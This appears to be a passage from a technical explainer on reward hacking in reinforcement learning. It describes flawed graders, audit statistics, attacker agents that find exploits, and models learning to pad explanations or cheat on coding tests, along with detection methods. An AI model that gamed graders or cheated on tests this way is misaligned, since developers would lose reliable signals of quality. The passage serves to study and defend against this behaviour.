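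Rajan used a similar method on graders for scientific tasks, corrupting correct outputs in known ways and running 780 corrupted versions through the graders. Five of the 40 graders accepted something clearly wrong. One accepted a table with all the locations missing, because it checked only the number of rows and the lowest value. An AI agent told to attack the tasks had finished four of the five with these flawed graders and passed none of them, so a failed attack is weak evidence that a grader is sound.

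### How often does the model do it?

A strategy that pays may still be one the model never tries. To find out, the developer can sample programs from the current model. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper limit on the rate after a clean result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean samples, the rate could still be 1%. A training run that generates 128,000 answers would then contain about 1,280 cases. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean samples.

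Small audits can therefore miss many false positives. In Zhang's audit of 16 programs per exercise, only programs that passed the original tests could reveal a false positive. On three exercises, between one and four programs passed and none was a false positive, yet false positives later made up more than half of the rewarded answers. Programs written during training also included false positives on 74 exercises where the audit had found none. The audit typically had 14 passing programs for each of these exercises, and finding no false positives among 14 programs is still consistent with a false-positive rate of 19%.

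The samples also have to be independent and come from the right population. Three hundred programs for one exercise provide little evidence about the other 499 exercises, and a sample from the untrained model puts no bound on what the trained model will do.

### Why an attacker's success isn't a rate

An attacker searches for a wrong answer that passes, and can stop after finding one. Success proves that such an answer exists, but the model might produce it once in ten attempts or once in ten billion.

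The share of tasks with a known exploit also depends on the attacker and the number of runs, even when the tests stay the same. On the 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks described earlier, the newer of Rajan's two attackers found exploits on more than twice as many tasks as the older one. Each of three runs of the newer attacker found exploits on 28 or 29 tasks, and together they found exploits on 35.

To see what tests miss in practice, Rajan examined 873 passing patches from the data used to train a coding agent. Of these, 169 (19.4%) behaved differently from the reference fix on a case described in the bug report. A language model judged 60 of the 169 (6.9% of all the patches) to be wrong and the rest harmless or unclear. With a second model's review included, the rate was 6.4% counting only patches that both models judged wrong, and 10.5% counting patches that either did. No person checked these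 verdicts. The patches and the attacks came from different tasks, so their figures aren't directly comparable, and only the patch figures estimate how often mistakes earn reward in the training data.

### Does training make it more common?

A short training run can show whether the model is starting to use the strategy more often. Suppose 12% of 1,000 sampled programs skip the unusual inputs before training, and 13% of another 1,000 do so after 100 steps. The 95% interval for the change runs from −1.9 to 3.9 percentage points, which is compatible with no growth and with growth of three points. The developer therefore needs more samples or a longer run.

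During training, the developer should also track a measure of true quality that doesn't affect the reward. In the example, this could be a hundred extra tests for each of 50 exercises that the model doesn't train on. If the reward rises while fewer programs pass the extra tests, the critic was right. If the extra tests fed into the reward, the model could learn to exploit their gaps too.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) show that a model's reward can rise while its true score falls. They trained a model to explain why a security policy had allowed or blocked a request. Requests had ten features with only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program could work out exactly which features mattered each time. One faulty grader rewarded explanations that named enough features to determine the decision, even if they also named irrelevant ones. The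 model's score from this grader reached 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. It had learned to pad its explanations, in one case naming eight features when three were enough. Models trained on the true score reached 0.871 on average.

### How well do audits predict training?

Audits before training predict where or how a reward will fail better than they predict how much harm it will do. In Zhang's experiment, false positives made up 45.9% of the rewarded answers on exercises that the audit had flagged and 2.1% on the others. Yet training on the weak tests hardly affected performance on new exercises.

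Arunkumar and colleagues audited graders by giving them pairs of explanations of known quality. They recorded how often each grader preferred the worse one and whether it tended to score too high or too low. Together with a short pilot run, these measurements predicted the kind of failure, such as padding or a reward the model stops learning from, but not its size. Training with the grader that led to padding gave results about 0.22 lower than training on the true score in the first set of runs, but only 0.02 to 0.10 lower in ten later runs with different software. The later runs are the better test because part of the audit was done after the first set.

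Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, made a more direct prediction. They started with models that cheated on about a quarter of their answers to coding tasks, and planned to catch some of the cheats with a stronger check. For each run, they added up the advantages that the planned rewards would give to cheating answers from the starting model. A positive total meant that training should reinforce cheating, and a negative total meant that training should suppress it. The sign predicted the outcome in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 whose predictions they had registered in advance. The size of the total didn't reliably predict which plan would work best, and they didn't compare the method with a simpler one.

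A grader's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a cruder guide. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, judges that were at most 81% accurate left a model worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Another grader, which had no answer key, correctly rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's, so a grader may become less accurate as the model it trains improves.

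### What to report

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for studies that train models on automatic graders. Its main items are:

- The grader's version and settings. Four configurations of common maths graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers written in different forms.
- False positive and false negative rates, with their uncertainty, on the model's own answers at the start and end of training.
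- Whether the errors are random or systematic, and how graders that are language models respond to attacks.
- A measure of true quality beside the training reward, for the final version of the model as well as the best one.
- Repeated runs, more than one family of models, and a comparison with random rewards.

Measuring the error rates twice is probably the most useful step for finding an incentive flaw, because a trigger like the word "python" in the experiment by Egashira and colleagues may show up only in the second measurement.

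### Repairs that create a flaw

Adding a test with an empty list would block the critic's program but leave the same gap in 299 other exercises. A careless repair can also create new problems, such as a test that rejects correct programs.

Scoring rules are easy to break this way. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance and it happens. She complains that her squared loss is still 0.16, so the organiser agrees to waive the loss whenever a forecast was on the right side of 50%. The table shows her expected loss for two possible forecasts if she believes the chance is 60%, where lower is better.

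| Report | Squared loss | Squared loss with the waiver |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.240 | 0.144 |
| 51% | 0.248 | 0.104 |

The repair turned honesty from the better choice into the worse one. With the waiver, someone whose belief q is above one half has an expected loss of (1 − q)p² for any report p above one half. Her best report is therefore just over 50%, whether her belief is 60% or 99%. The waiver removed the part of the loss that discouraged her from reporting too low a number. The fixed penalty for a wrong pick, described earlier, avoids this problem because an honest report already minimises the expected penalty.

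The organiser could have caught the mistake by comparing expected losses at a single belief. A developer who changes a grader should likewise repeat the earlier steps on the new version.

### When true quality is hard to measure

If a reliable check exists but is impractical to run on every answer, the developer can run it on selected answers. Li and colleagues sampled answers in groups and checked the groups with the fewest passing answers, where an undetected cheat gains the most. In a group of 16, a passing answer has an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only one to pass, but 0.56 if 12 pass. The researchers gave detected cheats a lower reward than ordinary failures.

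On one set of coding tasks, choosing which groups to check this way nearly eliminated cheating within about ten steps in all three runs. Checking groups in random order, with the same penalty and the same share of passing answers checked, left cheating between 36% and 52%. When caught cheats received only the reward for an ordinary failure, choosing groups this way worked no better than choosing them at random.

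Targeted checks overstate how common cheating is. Early in training, 55% to 63% of the targeted checks found a cheat, compared with 44% to 46% of the random ones. To estimate the rate, a developer should reserve some checks for a random sample. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that training will push the model towards any cheats the expensive check misses.

Sometimes there is no reliable check. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a simulation in which the same training record was compatible with different histories of true correctness. The record did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones that the grader had accepted, so no analysis of the reward curve could have shown which history was real.

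The developer can still plant errors in the few answers known to be good, or run the same kind of grader on a similar task where a program can compute the truth. It may also help to choose a grader that errs towards rejecting answers. In experiments by Arunkumar and colleagues, graders that scored too high did more damage than graders that scored too low with the same rate of ranking errors, though how much more is uncertain. None of this measures true quality on the real task, so the developer should limit how hard training optimises the reward and shouldn't cite a rising reward as evidence that the critic was wrong.
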